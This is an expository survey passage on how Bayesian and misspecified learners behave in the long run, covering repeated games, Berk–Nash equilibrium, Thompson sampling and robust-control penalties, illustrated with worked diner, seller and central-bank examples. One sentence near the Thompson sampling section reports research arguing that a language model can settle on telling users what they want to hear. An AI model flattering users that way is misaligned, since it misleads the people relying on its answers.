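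Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that making the prior rich enough to guarantee that it includes the opponent's strategy can be self-defeating. In many repeated games, if the players' beliefs are diverse in a certain sense, each player's optimal strategy is one that the opponent was certain the player would not use.

Matching pennies shows why. Two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. Suppose each player considers a set of strategies for the other and can learn to forecast any of them. Let $s$ be an optimal strategy for the first player that makes no random choices, and suppose the second player's set contains it. If the two sets are similarly diverse, the first player's set contains a strategy that computes each move of $s$ and shows the other side.

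If the first player followed $s$ against that opponent, he would lose every round. He can learn to forecast this opponent, so he would come to expect these losses. But he could win half the time on average by tossing his coin, so $s$ would not be optimal, which is a contradiction. The second player's set therefore cannot contain $s$.

Nachbar's *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2005) generalized the result. For a large class of repeated games, no beliefs meet three conditions at once: players can learn to forecast any strategies in the sets they consider, those sets contain optimal strategies, and the sets are diverse. This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which assumes a grain of truth. The prisoner's dilemma example meets that assumption because its set of strategies is narrow. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note that adding "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last action,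 would remove the grain of truth, because the optimal strategies would then fall outside the set.

Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, since Bayesian players will not use other strategies. With this weaker requirement, the conditions are compatible in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers. These include coordination games, where players do best by matching each other's choices, unlike matching pennies, where one player always wants to avoid a match.

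### Classes that contain their own best replies

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein observe that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. AIXI's prior, for example, includes all computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so two such agents would fall outside each other's priors. They solve this by giving the programs that define the class of environments access to a hypothetical device, a *reflective oracle*.

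The oracle answers questions about whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than some number. The program may itself consult the oracle. For example, it could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Either definite answer would be false. The oracle avoids this paradox because it may answer at random when the probability exactly equals the number in the question. If it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

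The strategy that defeats $s$ in matching pennies uses the same trick as this program. An agent with access to the oracle can ask which action its beliefs favour. When they favour neither, the oracle can answer randomly, so an opponent that consults the same oracle cannot reliably outguess the agent.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that the class of programs with such an oracle contains every computable strategy and the optimal strategies for Bayesian agents with priors over the class. Each agent's prior can therefore contain a grain of truth about the others. No program can compute the oracle exactly. A program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close the guesses are at any given time.

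A grain of truth is enough for approximate Nash behaviour if the agents know the rules and payoffs of the game. If they must learn these too, a Bayesian agent can avoid an action forever because it believes the action might be a trap, as in the previous section. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that agents using Thompson sampling explore enough to converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any unknown computable environment.

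*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses reflective oracles for a different kind of agent, one that predicts its own actions as well as everything else. Each of the agent's models describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The prior favours universes with short programs, and a universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two different agents. The agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose, unlike the learners in the first section, which drew no inference from their own actions.

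In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 0.25 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so a player who considers only the effects of its action defects. An agent that faces an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice. It therefore expects 0.75 from cooperating and 0.25 from defecting, so it cooperates.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that, if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, these agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is the best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are correlated with the others'. The stronger *embedded equilibrium* requires the policies to be optimal given how similar the agents really are. Merging does not guarantee an embedded equilibrium, because an agent can stay wrong about what the others would do if it took an action it has stopped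 taking.

Suppose two such agents always cooperate and consider only the current round. Each earns 0.75 per round. Defecting would earn 1 if the other cooperated and 0.25 if the other defected. Each keeps cooperating as long as it believes that, if it defected, the other would also defect with probability at least 1/3. Because neither ever defects, neither finds out whether this belief is true.

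## A learner whose models are all wrong

The guarantees so far require the learner's prior to include the true model, like the grain of truth that players need in a repeated game. Many learners' priors do not include it. For example, a seller who assumes that demand follows a straight line has ruled out every curve. Fudenberg and colleagues point out in their 2017 paper on active learning that any prior with a few adjustable parameters gives probability zero to most possible payoff functions.

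A misspecified learner's beliefs often still settle on whichever of its models best fit the data. If the learner's own actions produce the data, a change of action can change which models fit best.

### Berk's theorem

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk studied a misspecified learner that observes independent draws from one distribution and has no action to choose. He proved that its posterior concentrates on the models with the smallest KL divergence from that distribution.

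With two models, the law of large numbers is enough to show this. Each observation $y$ adds $\log q_1(y)-\log q_2(y)$ to the log-odds for model 1 against model 2. On average this equals $D_2-D_1$, where $D_i$ is the KL divergence of the truth from model $i$. After $n$ observations the log-odds are therefore about $n(D_2-D_1)$, which grows without limit if model 1 fits better. For the diner who was sure that the Bell's figure was 0.6 or 0.7 when it was 0.9, the divergences are 0.226 nats for 0.6 and 0.116 nats for 0.7. The odds for 0.7 typically reach a hundred to one after about 42 evenings.

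If two models fit equally well, the log-odds have no trend and wander forever, as they did for the learner who considered only 1/4 and 3/4 for a fair coin. Berk's theorem identifies the set of best-fitting models but not how the learner divides its probability among them.

### When actions produce the data

For a learner that acts, let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of periods so far in which it took action $a$, and $D_a(\theta)$ the KL divergence of model $\theta$ from the truth for that action. The average divergence per period is

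$$K(\theta,\sigma)=\sum_a \sigma(a)\,D_a(\theta).$$

Esponda and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on models whose $K$ is close to the smallest available, even if the shares never converge. One model may always have a slightly smaller $K$ than the others without the learner becoming certain of it. If the gap in $K$ shrinks like $1/t$, the model's total lead in log-likelihood stays bounded.

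The best fit therefore depends on how often the learner takes each action. Suppose the true figures are still 0.6 for the Anchor and 0.9 for the Bell, but the diner considers only the pairs (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.9). The first pair is right only about the Anchor, and the second only about the Bell. On average, an evening at the Anchor favors the first pair by 0.02 nats, while an evening at the Bell favors the second by 0.79 nats. The second pair fits better only if she spends more than about one evening in forty at the Bell.

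Now suppose she goes to the Bell only on evenings 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By evening 256, her nine visits have given her about 7.1 nats of evidence for the second pair, and all her meals at the Anchor have given her 5.0 for the first. By evening 1,024, the totals are 8.7 for the second pair and 20.4 for the first. She becomes certain that the Bell is poor, although she never stops going and nine in ten of her meals there are good. With a correctly specified prior, rare visits would have been enough for her to learn the truth, but here an action whose share of her evenings goes to zero has almost no influence on what she believes.

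### Berk–Nash equilibrium

If a learner settles on one action, nearly all of the learner's data eventually comes from that action. In 2016 Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo used this fact to define the *Berk–Nash equilibrium*. An action $a$ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it maximizes current expected utility under some belief that gives all its probability to the models with the smallest $D_a(\theta)$, which are the models that best fit the data $a$ produces.

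If one of the learner's models is correct, the best-fitting models predict the results of $a$ perfectly, and the definition reduces to self-confirming equilibrium. Otherwise, the learner's forecasts can be wrong even for the action it takes.

### An overconfident worker

Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study a person who overrates their own ability and tries to learn about something else that affects their results. Suppose a manager's output is

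$$A+b-0.2\,(a-b)^2+\text{noise},$$

where $A$ is the manager's ability, $b$ is the quality of the team and $a$ is how much work the manager delegates. The best choice is $a=b$. The true values are $A=10$ and $b=5$, but the manager is certain that $A=11$. The manager considers any $b$ from 3 to 7 and learns about it from output.

Suppose first that company rules fix $a$ at 5, which happens to be the best choice. Average output is 15, and the best-fitting $b$ is the one that predicts this average:

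$$15=11+b-0.2\,(5-b)^2.$$

The solution is 4.15, so the manager underrates the team by 0.85. The manager has to explain the missing unit of ability, and blames most of it on the team and the rest on having delegated too much.

A manager who can choose how much to delegate will then delegate less, which lowers output. The manager doesn't see delegating less as a mistake and concludes that the team is even worse than it seemed. The table shows what happens if the manager keeps each action long enough to find the best-fitting $b$ and then changes the action to match it.

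| Round | Work delegated | Average output | Team quality inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 15.00 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 4.15 | 14.85 | 3.87 |
| 3 | 3.87 | 14.74 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 14.69 | 3.69 |
| Limit | 3.62 | 14.62 | 3.62 |

At the limit, the action equals the belief, so the manager sees no loss from delegating the wrong amount and attributes the whole shortfall to the team. If $e$ is the error about $b$, the shortfall consists of the missing unit of ability and the loss of $0.2e^2$ from delegating too little:

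$$e=1+0.2\,e^2.$$

The relevant solution is $e=1.38$, so being free to act on the belief has raised the error from 0.85. A Bayesian manager would adjust after every result and keep using the old data, which slows the decline. The decline still ends at the same point, because the share of periods spent near the early actions goes to zero.

In the limit, which is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the manager delegates 3.62 and correctly expects an average output of 14.62. The manager also believes that delegating 5 would lower output to 14.24, when it would actually raise it to 15. The diner had a similar mistaken belief about the Bell, but enough visits would have corrected it. The manager started at the best action and learned to move away from it despite having plenty of data about it.

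The final error is larger when delegating the wrong amount lowers output more. It is 1.13 if the coefficient is 0.1 instead of 0.2, and 1.67 if the coefficient is 0.24. An underconfident manager, who is certain that $A=9$, does much better. With the action fixed at 5, this manager overrates the team by 1.38. When the manager can act on that belief, delegating too much lowers output, which makes the team look less impressive and reduces the error to 0.85.

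Heidhues and colleagues prove that an overconfident learner's beliefs converge under weak conditions. They also identify a broad class of situations in which learning makes the learner's beliefs less accurate and their performance worse.

### Which actions can last

An action can be a Berk–Nash equilibrium and still not last. *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2021) shows why with the example of a seller choosing a price. The most each customer would pay is spread evenly between 3 and 7. The seller overestimates the spread and thinks it runs either from 0 to 8 (the low range) or from 2 to 10 (the high range). Two of the possible prices, 4 and 5, are enough to show the problem.

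| Price | True chance of a sale | Chance under the low range | Chance under the high range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The best price is 4 under the low range and 5 under the high one. At a price of 5, the two ranges fit the data equally badly, so a belief in the high range is consistent with the data. A price of 5 is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

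A myopic seller nevertheless cannot stay at 5 forever. Each sale at 5 multiplies the odds for the high range by 5/3, and each refusal multiplies them by 3/5. Sales and refusals are equally likely, so the log-odds rise and fall without a trend. Eventually refusals outnumber sales by enough to make the low range more probable, and the seller switches to 4. At that price the high range gives exactly the right probability of a sale, so it becomes more probable again as data accumulate. The seller then returns to 5, and the cycle repeats.

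Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack therefore define a stricter standard. An action is a *uniform* Berk–Nash equilibrium if, for each of its best-fitting models, the action is optimal under some belief that gives probability only to models with the same predictions for that action. They prove that any action the learner can settle on is a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium, however patient the learner is. The price of 5 fails the equilibrium condition for the low range. The theorem requires finitely many actions and outcomes, and a prior that does not give too little probability to the models near any model in the class.

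They also show which actions are stable. An action is *uniformly strict* if it is the only optimal one under every belief over its best-fitting models. These are exactly the actions the learner settles on with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if its initial beliefs are concentrated closely enough on models that fit the action about as well as possible.

A learner that starts with different beliefs may settle on a different action. Suppose a firm produces 1 or 2 units, and a competitor sees this and then also produces 1 or 2. The competitor produces 2 with probability 2/3 if the firm produces 1, but only 1/3 if the firm produces 2. The firm wrongly believes that its own output has no effect on the competitor. The price is $4.5-Q$, where $Q$ is total output, and production costs nothing.

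Producing 2 earns the firm 2.33 on average and producing 1 earns 1.83. But a firm that produces 1 usually faces a competitor that produces 2. The firm expects this to continue whatever it produces, so it thinks that producing 2 would earn only 1.67. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack prove that when a learner thinks its actions do not affect outcomes, it has a positive probability of settling on any uniformly strict equilibrium, from any prior with the same support. Both outputs are uniformly strict equilibria, so the firm could settle on either one.

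This result does not extend to every kind of misspecification. In another of their examples, a central bank chooses between a floating currency and a peg to the dollar. The peg is better and uniformly strict. A bank that starts out nearly sure that speculators would attack the peg lets the currency float forever, and so learns nothing about attacks on a peg.

### A seller whose prices never settle

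In 1991 the economist Yaw Nyarko showed that a misspecified learner's actions can cycle forever. His example was a seller who is wrong about demand. As Fudenberg and colleagues (2017) explain it, customers are not very sensitive to price when it is low but very sensitive when it is high. The seller assumes they are equally sensitive at every price. A low price makes customers look insensitive, so the seller raises it. At the higher price they look sensitive, so the seller lowers it again.

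A small change to the previous example produces such a cycle. Suppose the true values run from 2.8 to 6.8, so that the chance of a sale is 0.70 at a price of 4 and 0.45 at a price of 5. The seller still considers only the low range, under which 4 is the best price, and the high range, under which 5 is. At 5, each customer provides on average 0.051 nats of evidence for the low range. At 4, each customer provides on average 0.076 nats for the high range. The best price under each model therefore produces evidence for the other model, so neither price is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A myopic seller keeps switching forever between 5, charged while the high range is more probable, and 4, charged while the low range is.

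The seller's record is strange under either model, but Bayes' rule compares the two models only with each other. (A seller who suspects that both are wrong can also end up cycling, for a different reason, which the next section explains.)

Although the price never settles, the share of customers who see each price does. Esponda and colleagues describe how such shares evolve. After each period,

$$\sigma_{t+1}=\sigma_t+\frac{1}{t+1}\left(\mathbf 1_{t+1}-\sigma_t\right),$$

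where $\mathbf 1_{t+1}$ gives weight 1 to the latest action and 0 to the others. The action depends on the learner's belief, which in the long run depends only on the shares. The shares therefore drive their own evolution, always moving towards an action that is optimal under the models that currently fit best. Esponda and colleagues prove that in the long run the shares closely track the solutions of a continuous-time version of this rule.

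For the seller, the two kinds of evidence balance when $0.051\,\sigma(5)=0.076\,\sigma(4)$, so the seller charges 5 about 60% of the time. If the share of 5 is higher than this, the low range fits better and the seller charges 4, which lowers the share. If it is lower, the seller charges 5, which raises it. Average revenue is 2.47 per customer, 12% less than the 2.80 that a constant price of 4 would earn.

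Beliefs can settle even when actions do not. Suppose the seller considers every range from $m$ to $m+8$, with $m$ anywhere between 0 and 2. Above $m=1$ the best price is 5, but $m=0.6$ best fits the data generated at that price. Below $m=1$ the best price is 4, and $m=1.6$ best fits the data. The belief therefore converges to $m=1$, where the two prices look equally good, and the seller keeps using both, charging 5 to about 62% of customers. Esponda and colleagues prove that beliefs almost surely converge whenever the models form a single interval, each mix of actions has a unique best-fitting model, and only finitely many models can be limits. They note that most applications in the literature have a one-dimensional class of models.

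With more dimensions, even the share of time spent on each action may cycle. In one example, a learner has three actions and doesn't realize that they affect the outcome. Data from the first action make the second look best, data from the second make the third look best, and data from the third make the first look best. Taking each action a third of the time would be an equilibrium, but any small imbalance grows, and the shares almost surely cycle forever. Because the shares are averages over the whole past, the length of each cycle grows in proportion to the time already passed.

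Patience can make the learner worse off. Fudenberg and colleagues (2017) add a third, uninformative price between two informative ones. As before, each extreme price refutes the model that recommends it. A sufficiently impatient seller eventually charges the middle price forever, earning on average 1 more per unit of time than at either of the others. A sufficiently patient seller never charges it, because at intermediate beliefs it always seems worth paying to find out which model is true. Since neither model is true, the seller keeps paying for information forever without settling on either one.

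### Thompson sampling with wrong models

A Thompson sampler draws a model from its posterior and acts on it. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) classifies every possible outcome for a Thompson sampler with two actions and two models, both of which may be wrong.

If the same action is optimal under both models, the learner always takes it, and Berk's theorem applies. If the optimal actions differ, what happens in the long run depends on which model fits better under each action. The seller's two ranges can produce all three cases, depending on the true demand.

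| True chance of a sale at 4 | True chance of a sale at 5 | Data at 4 favour | Data at 5 favour | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.45 | High range | Low range | Switches between 4 and 5 forever |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | Low range | High range | Settles on 4 or on 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.52 | High range | High range | Settles on 5 |

Dai and colleagues call the first case *self-defeating*. The learner's belief never converges, but its probability distribution does, so the long-run chance that the belief is near any given value doesn't depend on where it started. The seller again charges about 60% of customers a price of 5, because the evidence has to balance here too.

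The second case is *self-confirming*, meaning that charging the price that is best according to a model produces evidence for that model. Which model the seller comes to believe depends on chance in the early sales. A seller who settles on a price of 4 earns 2.40 per customer forever instead of 2.75.

In the third case, *uniform dominance*, the high range fits better at both prices, so the seller becomes certain of it and charges 5. This earns 2.60 per customer, whereas charging 4 would earn 2.80. The model that best predicts sales leads the seller to the worse price because KL divergence measures how well a model predicts without accounting for the revenue lost through its errors.

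Dai and colleagues also apply their classification to a seller who is wrong about how sharply demand falls as the price rises. A seller who overestimates this always eventually settles on one price. A seller who underestimates it may keep switching forever, because high prices sell less than either model predicts and low prices sell more. Which model the data from an action tend to favor does not depend on how the learner chose that action, so the same three cases arise under other rules for choosing actions based on the posterior. When there are many models, Dai and colleagues expect that the learner will usually rule out most of them, and that any lasting fluctuation will involve only a few.

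In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash theory to language models. They argue that if a language model's assumptions about its users don't distinguish approval from accuracy, it can settle on telling users what they want to hear, or keep switching between that and accurate answers.

### Choosing between equally good fits

When several models fit equally well, Berk's theorem does not determine which of them the learner comes to believe. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, answers this question for learners with a continuum of models and a smooth, positive prior density.

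In Jin's main example, a woman's career is not advancing, and two measures of her results both average zero. She explains these results by her ability $q$ and her circumstances $c$, each between 0 and 1. Her models predict averages of $q(c-d)$ and $q(q-c)$, where $d$ is a known threshold between 0 and 1. Two kinds of explanation fit perfectly. In the first, which Jin calls self-blame, she has no ability ($q=0$) and $c$ can take any value. In the second, which Jin calls circumstance-blame, her ability and circumstances both equal $d$.

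After $t$ periods, the data have ruled out most models with a KL divergence well above $1/t$. The remaining models near $q=0$ form a strip of width about $1/\sqrt t$, and those near the point $(d,d)$ form a disc of radius about $1/\sqrt t$. The strip's area is larger than the disc's by a factor of about $\sqrt t$, so the odds for self-blame grow like $\sqrt t$, although it fits no better. A hundred times as much data makes the odds ten times higher. The prior density changes these odds only by a constant factor, so it cannot reverse the outcome.

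In general, Jin counts the coincidences that an explanation needs, meaning the equations that must hold exactly. Self-blame needs one and circumstance-blame needs two. It also matters how exactly each one must hold. If the KL divergence grows like the power $2\rho_\ell$ of the amount by which coincidence $\ell$ fails, and these effects add up, the posterior weight of the explanation shrinks like $t^{-\lambda}$, with

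$$\lambda=\frac12\sum_\ell\frac1{\rho_\ell}.$$

The learner comes to believe the explanation with the smallest $\lambda$. Here $\lambda$ is 1/2 for self-blame and 1 for circumstance-blame, so she blames herself. If the fit near $(d,d)$ worsened only with the sixth power of the error, $\lambda$ for circumstance-blame would be 1/3, and she would blame her circumstances instead. She therefore favours explanations that need few coincidences, and coincidences that only have to hold roughly.

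This selection also limits what a learner can keep believing about actions she does not take. Suppose she can stay in her job, which has a threshold of 0.6, or switch to one whose threshold she believes is 0.3. The second job costs her an extra 0.05 per period, and neither job actually produces anything. Doing the second job forever is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, because she can believe that $q$ and $c$ are both 0.3. That belief explains her results in the second job and implies that the first would yield −0.09, which is worse than the −0.05 she gets now.

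But the longer she stays in the second job, the more she blames herself. If she has no ability, the first job yields 0 and the second still costs 0.05, so she returns to the first. Jin calls an action a *singular equilibrium* if it is optimal under some belief over the best-fitting models with the smallest $\lambda$, and proves that a learner can settle only on such actions.

This test does not rule out the diner's mistake. Suppose she starts with a smooth prior over all pairs of figures and then eats only at the Anchor. Every pair with the correct figure for the Anchor fits perfectly, and each requires the same single coincidence, so $\lambda$ is the same whatever the Bell's figure is. Her belief about the Bell still depends on her prior and her few early meals there. Jin's result rules out false beliefs that require extra coincidences, but many of the false beliefs in earlier sections don't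 require any.

The selection can even drive a learner away from the best action. In another of Jin's examples, an underconfident person makes several decisions without knowing how much wrong ones hurt her results. When she gets them all right, small changes to them make no difference to her results. This could be because every decision is exactly right, which requires one coincidence per decision, or because decisions don't matter, which requires only one coincidence in total. With three or more decisions, she comes to believe that they don't matter and goes back to a default that takes no effort.

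Jin also finds cycles that do not depend on misspecification. Suppose the woman is a scientist with the results described above and a threshold of 0.5. She can become a manager instead, at a cost of 0.1 per period, and she believes that scientific ability makes people worse managers. Her models predict averages of $2(0.5-q)$ and $c-0.5$ for the two measures of her results as a manager. The true values of $q$ and $c$ are both 0.5, and one of her models has these values.

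While she works as a scientist, her beliefs drift towards self-blame. If she had no scientific ability, she would expect to earn at least 0.4 per period as a manager, so she switches. Her results as a manager fit only the truth, under which management loses 0.1 and science yields 0, so she switches back. Her beliefs then drift towards self-blame again, and the cycle repeats forever, but the switches become rarer. Each period as a manager yields at least 0.5 nats of evidence against self-blame, while the odds for it grow only like the square root of the time she spends as a scientist. By a rough calculation, her total time as a scientist must grow by a factor of about 2.7 for each further period as a manager.

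This is consistent with the earlier result that a correctly specified learner's beliefs converge. With a continuum of models, that result, like Doob's theorem, allows exceptions on a set of possible truths with prior probability zero, and (0.5, 0.5) is in that set. Jin's method can find some members of the set. If the truth is close but not equal to (0.5, 0.5), the learner's average results as a scientist are not exactly zero, and enough data will refute self-blame.

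## A learner that fears its models are wrong

The misspecified learners of the previous section trust their models completely, even when none of the models predicts the data well. A more cautious learner allows for the chance that all its models are wrong, and subtracts a penalty from the expected utility of actions that would do badly if they were. But the penalty can stop the learner from taking an action whose results would have shown that its model was right.

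### The robust-control penalty

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the usual form of this penalty, *robust control*, into economics in 2001. The learner imagines an opponent who can replace a model's outcome distribution $q$ with a worse one, $p$, but who pays more the further $p$ is from $q$. The value of an action under the model is then

$$v_\lambda(q)=\min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u]+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q)\right\},$$

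where $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ is the KL divergence of $q$ from $p$. The number $\lambda$ measures fear and has nothing to do with Jin's exponent in the previous section. When $\lambda$ is small, the opponent pays so much for any departure that it hardly changes the model.

A learner with several models can average these values, weighting each by its posterior probability. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) derives a more pessimistic criterion from axioms about choice. This criterion uses the lowest value across the models instead of the average.

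The minimum has a closed form:

$$v_\lambda(q)=-\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_q\left[e^{-\lambda u}\right].$$

*The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (Hashidate, 2026) gives a short proof. Let $p^*$ be the distribution obtained by multiplying each probability in $q$ by $e^{-\lambda u}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For any other $p$, the expression in braces exceeds the closed form by $\mathrm{KL}(p,p^*)/\lambda$, so $p^*$ is the opponent's best choice. For small $\lambda$ the value is approximately $\mathbb{E}_q[u]-\frac\lambda2\mathrm{Var}_q(u)$, which tends to expected utility as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

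Suppose the diner can eat at the Anchor or at home, where her meals always have utility 0.55. Her only model correctly gives the Anchor a 0.6 chance of a good meal. With $\lambda=1$ she values the Anchor at $-\log(0.4+0.6e^{-1})=0.48$, because the imagined opponent lowers the chance of a good meal to 0.36 and incurs a penalty of 0.12 for doing so. She therefore stays at home, collects no data on the Anchor and, if $\lambda$ never changes, stays at home forever. With $\lambda=0.1$ she values the Anchor at 0.59 and goes there. She is indifferent between the two at $\lambda=0.41$.

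Caution harms learning less when the data do not depend on the learner's choices. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) studies a decision maker whose strategy guards against the least favourable source of signals. If the signals actually come from a fixed, informative source, she still learns the truth, but more slowly than an ordinary Bayesian.

### A fear that depends on the record

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, lets $\lambda$ change with how well the models have explained the past. Take the highest likelihood that any of the learner's models gives to the data, and the highest that any distribution in a much wider class gives. Let $L_t$ be the logarithm of the second divided by the first. The learner is myopic, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and sets

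$$\lambda_t=\frac{L_t}{c\,t}.$$

The constant $c$ sets how much misfit the learner tolerates. Fear is therefore proportional to the average misfit per period.

Suppose a friend pays for the diner's first ten meals at the Anchor and only three are good, which has a probability of 4% under her model. The log-likelihood of these meals is 1.84 nats higher if the chance of a good meal is 0.3 than if it is 0.6, as she believes. With $c=0.1$, $\lambda$ is 1.84 and she values the Anchor at 0.38, so she starts eating at home. Her model explains the meals at home perfectly, so $L_t$ stays at 1.84 while $t$ grows. After about 35 evenings at home, $\lambda$ falls below 0.41 and she goes back to the Anchor.

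Another bad meal may frighten her away again. But her model is correct, so the average misfit goes to zero and she eventually eats at the Anchor every evening. More generally, suppose a learner settles on an action whose results one of its models predicts correctly. Lanzani proves that if $\lambda$ goes to zero whenever the average misfit does, that action is a self-confirming equilibrium under ordinary expected utility, so the penalty doesn't matter in the long run.

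### Three long-run attitudes when the models are wrong

In Lanzani's simplest example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the learner considers only the probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. It can bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1, or stay out and get 0. It sees every toss whether or not it bets. A probability of 0.4 fits the data better than 0.9, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats against 0.31, so a learner that maximizes expected utility ends up always betting on tails. It expects to gain 0.2 per toss but loses 0.2 on average.

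With the rule above, $\lambda$ approaches $0.081/c$. Under the model that fits better, a bet on tails has positive value only if $\lambda$ is below 0.405. The learner therefore does not bet if $c$ is below 0.2, and keeps losing money if $c$ is above 0.2.

Lanzani also considers learners that react more weakly or more strongly to misfit. The table shows how each learner must evaluate actions if it settles on an action whose results none of its models predicts correctly.

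| Type of learner | Example of a rule for $\lambda_t$ | Long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | $L_t/t^{3/2}$ | Expected utility, as in a Berk–Nash equilibrium |
| Proportional | $L_t/(ct)$ | Robust control, with $\lambda$ equal to the best model's KL divergence divided by $c$ |
| Demanding | $L_t/\sqrt t$ | *Maxmin*: the worst case that its models do not rule out |

The demanding learner avoids the lenient learner's continuing losses on the coin, but it overreacts to tiny errors. Suppose the true chance of heads is 0.41 and the learner considers only 0.4. Betting on tails earns 0.18 per toss, and under the proportional rule with $c=0.1$, $\lambda$ approaches a harmless 0.002. Under the demanding rule, $\lambda$ grows like $0.0002\sqrt t$, so after about four million tosses the learner refuses the bet, even though its model is off by only 0.01.

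Lanzani compares the rules precisely using two requirements. *Safety* means earning, on average, almost as much as the learner could guarantee itself whatever happened. *Consistency* means earning almost the best possible average when some model is almost exactly right. For a suitable $c$, the proportional rule meets both requirements, and there are problems in which every more lenient or more demanding rule fails at least one. The theorem does not guarantee that the same $c$ works for every problem.

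The theorem also assumes that the same single model fits best whatever the learner does. This excludes bandit problems such as the choice between the Anchor and the Bell. Lanzani reports that the proportional rule is also consistent in bandit problems if the learner is patient enough.

Fear can reduce the errors that a wrong model causes. Under a progressive income tax, a worker who mistakes the average tax rate for the rate on the next pound earned will work too much. If their tax bills don't fit this simple model, the worker becomes wary of income taxed in ways they don't understand, and works less. Lanzani cites a study by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40% of people held beliefs that matched this mistake, but 20% fewer acted on them.

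In other cases, fear makes the error worse. A buyer who overlooks that sellers of better goods ask for higher prices will bid too low. When the buyer's models fit the results poorly, a bid of zero becomes more attractive because its payoff is certain, and the buyer may leave the market.

### Why fear can come and go

A learner with a misspecified model may never settle on one choice. Suppose the diner's only model still gives the Anchor a 0.6 chance of a good meal, but the true chance is 0.3. Each meal there adds 0.18 nats of misfit on average. If she ate there every evening, $\lambda$ would approach 1.84 (with $c=0.1$), and she would switch to eating at home. If she ate at home every evening, $\lambda$ would fall to zero, and she would go back to the Anchor. In the long run $\lambda$ stays close to 0.41, where home and the Anchor look equally good to her, and she eats at the Anchor on 22%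 of evenings.

In Nyarko's example, the seller's belief swings between two models. The diner has only one model, and her trust in it rises and falls. Her average utility is 0.49, compared with 0.30 if she trusted the model completely and 0.55 if she always stayed at home.

Better-than-expected results also make her distrust her model, because $L_t$ measures misfit in either direction. If the Anchor's true figure were 0.9, she would eat there on only 18% of evenings and average 0.61, whereas she would average 0.90 if she trusted her model completely.

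Lanzani proves that any long-run shares of actions must balance in this way. Every action that the learner takes in a lasting share of periods must be optimal at the level of fear those shares produce. Lanzani adds that a learner close to indifference has little reason to look for the cycle and break it. But the diner is indifferent only according to her own model. When the true figure is 0.3, she loses 0.25 on each visit to the Anchor.

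Lanzani's main application is a central bank that chooses between a conservative monetary policy and an aggressive one, which accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment. The bank's models include this trade-off but omit that the aggressive policy also makes inflation more variable. Under the conservative policy, the bank's forecasts are good, so it becomes less afraid that its models are wrong and switches to the aggressive policy. Its inflation forecasts then fail, and it returns to the conservative policy.

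If $c$ is small enough, the bank cannot settle on either policy. It tends to spend more time on the aggressive policy when the trade-off it can actually exploit is better. Lanzani points out that this pattern fits cycles economists have documented in actual monetary policy. The fit is weak evidence for this cause, since changes in the bank's beliefs, which Lanzani's assumptions deliberately exclude, could also produce cycles.

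### A cost for complicated worst cases

Fudenberg and Mudekereza (2026), in *Complexity and Misspecification*, study a learner that also prefers simple stories about what could go wrong. The imagined opponent now pays a second cost, for spreading probability over many outcomes:

$$\min_p\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u]+\frac1\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p,q)+m\lambda H(p)\right\}.$$

Here $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$ is the *entropy* of $p$. It is zero if one outcome is certain and 0.69 if two outcomes each have probability 1/2. The number $m$ sets how strongly the learner prefers simple worst cases.

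In their example, a risky option pays 1 with probability 0.7 under the learner's model, and otherwise nothing. A safe option also has a "good" or "bad" outcome, with equal probability, but pays 0.583 either way. With $\lambda=1$ and no complexity cost, the risky option is worth 0.584, slightly more than the safe one. With a complexity cost of 0.4 per unit of entropy, the risky option is worth 0.860 and the safe one 0.861, so the learner prefers the safe option.

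Both values rise because the opponent faces an extra penalty. The risky option's value rises less because the opponent can lower it with a simple scenario in which the bad outcome is likely. The safe option has the same payoff under either outcome, so no such scenario exists for it, and its worst case remains an even chance of the two.

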